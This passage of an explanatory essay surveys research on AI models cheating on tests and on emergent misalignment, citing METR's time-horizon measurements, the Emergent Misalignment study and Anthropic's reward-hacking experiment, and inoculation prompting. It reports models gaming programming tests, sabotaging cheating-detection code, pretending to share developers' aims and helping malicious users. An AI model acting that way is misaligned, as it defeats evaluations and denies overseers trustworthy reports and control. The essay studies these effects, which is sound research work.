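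Cheating can also make a system's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating.

Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of eight-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20 per cent and fails the rest. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent, so its time horizon is shorter than eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60 per cent and the horizon is longer than eight hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts makes the rate 50 per cent and the horizon eight hours.

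These results show that models cheat, but not how much of the cheating came from a reward that favoured it. Researchers have to follow a model through training to find that out.

### Bad behaviour that spread from insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. Anyone reasoning from the training would have predicted more insecure code, and the model did produce it. But when asked questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

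It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions the researchers selected, and about 6 per cent of the time to a larger set they fixed in advance. The second figure is a better guide to how far the behaviour spread, because the researchers could not have picked those questions for their striking answers. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

Before publishing, the researchers asked others in the field to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without telling them which were real. The respondents rated the actual results as highly surprising. Their ratings matter because many people have since offered explanations that make the result sound obvious. One explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from human text to imitate many kinds of character, and a malicious programmer is one character who would write such code without a warning. Training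 may then have made that character more likely in general.

On that account, the training examples fit both a narrow habit of writing insecure code and a broader malicious character, just as the maze with red doors fits two different aims. The researchers' comparison provides some evidence for this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model malicious elsewhere, so the code alone was not enough to cause the wider change.

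### Changing the instructions but not the reward

Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, so their experiment did not test what happens when a model learns to cheat through reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) by teaching a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then training it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, which the researchers called unsurprising.

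The researchers were surprised that, as the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts. Ordinary safety training with conversational prompts made it behave well in similar conversations, but not in tasks where it acted more independently.

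This experiment shows that the spread can happen, but not how often in practice, because the researchers gave the model the knowledge and chose tasks they knew were easy to exploit. They then repeated the training with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of tasks, but the wider bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

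| What training strengthened | What the request said | Behaviour on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | Nothing about security flaws | Malicious answers to some unrelated questions |
| Writing insecure code | The code was for a security class | Almost no malicious answers |
| Cheating on programming tests | Nothing to permit cheating | Sabotage, deception and help for malicious users |
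| Cheating on programming tests | Cheating was acceptable | 75 to 90 per cent less bad behaviour |

In a simpler example, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training instructions told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English, still in capitals, when the instruction was absent. They suggest that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

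A prediction based only on the reward fails here. The models trained with and without permission to cheat had the same reward scheme, and both cheated, but they behaved very differently elsewhere. Saying that both learned "to cheat" leaves out what they learned about when cheating was acceptable. A better description of the training pressure would include the instructions, just as a biologist has to know which cues accompany a situation as well as what selection favours in it.

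Before Anthropic's experiment, researchers already had reason to expect, from the security class example, that permission would limit the spread. This expectation was right about the direction of the effect, and it concerned tasks unlike those in training. But it was based on evidence about how models generalise, not on working out which behaviour scores best.

### Predictions made before training

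Researchers can fix their predictions before testing a model or, to meet a stricter standard, before training it. Fascendini and colleagues registered their plan before testing, which protects against choosing an analysis to fit the data, but the models had already been trained. Although they later accepted some additional answers to the riddles as correct, the main result was the same under their original scoring.

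*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) comes closer to the second. Before giving eleven models further training, the researchers measured how easily a simple formula could extract each of 70 kinds of fact from the numbers inside the models. For example, a model that knows which country each city is in might be taught an invented code word for the country of some of those cities. The easier it is to extract the country from the model, the better the model should be at giving the right code word for the other cities.

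The measure predicted how well new knowledge carried over after training, and was a better predictor than whether the model could recall the original facts. In one model, the correlation was about 0.93, which accounts for about 86 per cent of the variation. It hardly changed when the researchers repeated the training three times with different invented facts.

But researchers can measure something before training and look for a relationship only after they have both sets of numbers, so an early measurement doesn't amount to a published forecast. The study also concerns knowledge, and it doesn't show that the same measure would predict whether a model will flatter or cheat. To test that, researchers could measure a model before training, publish how often they expect it to cheat when instructions forbid it, and then train several copies and compare the results with their forecast.
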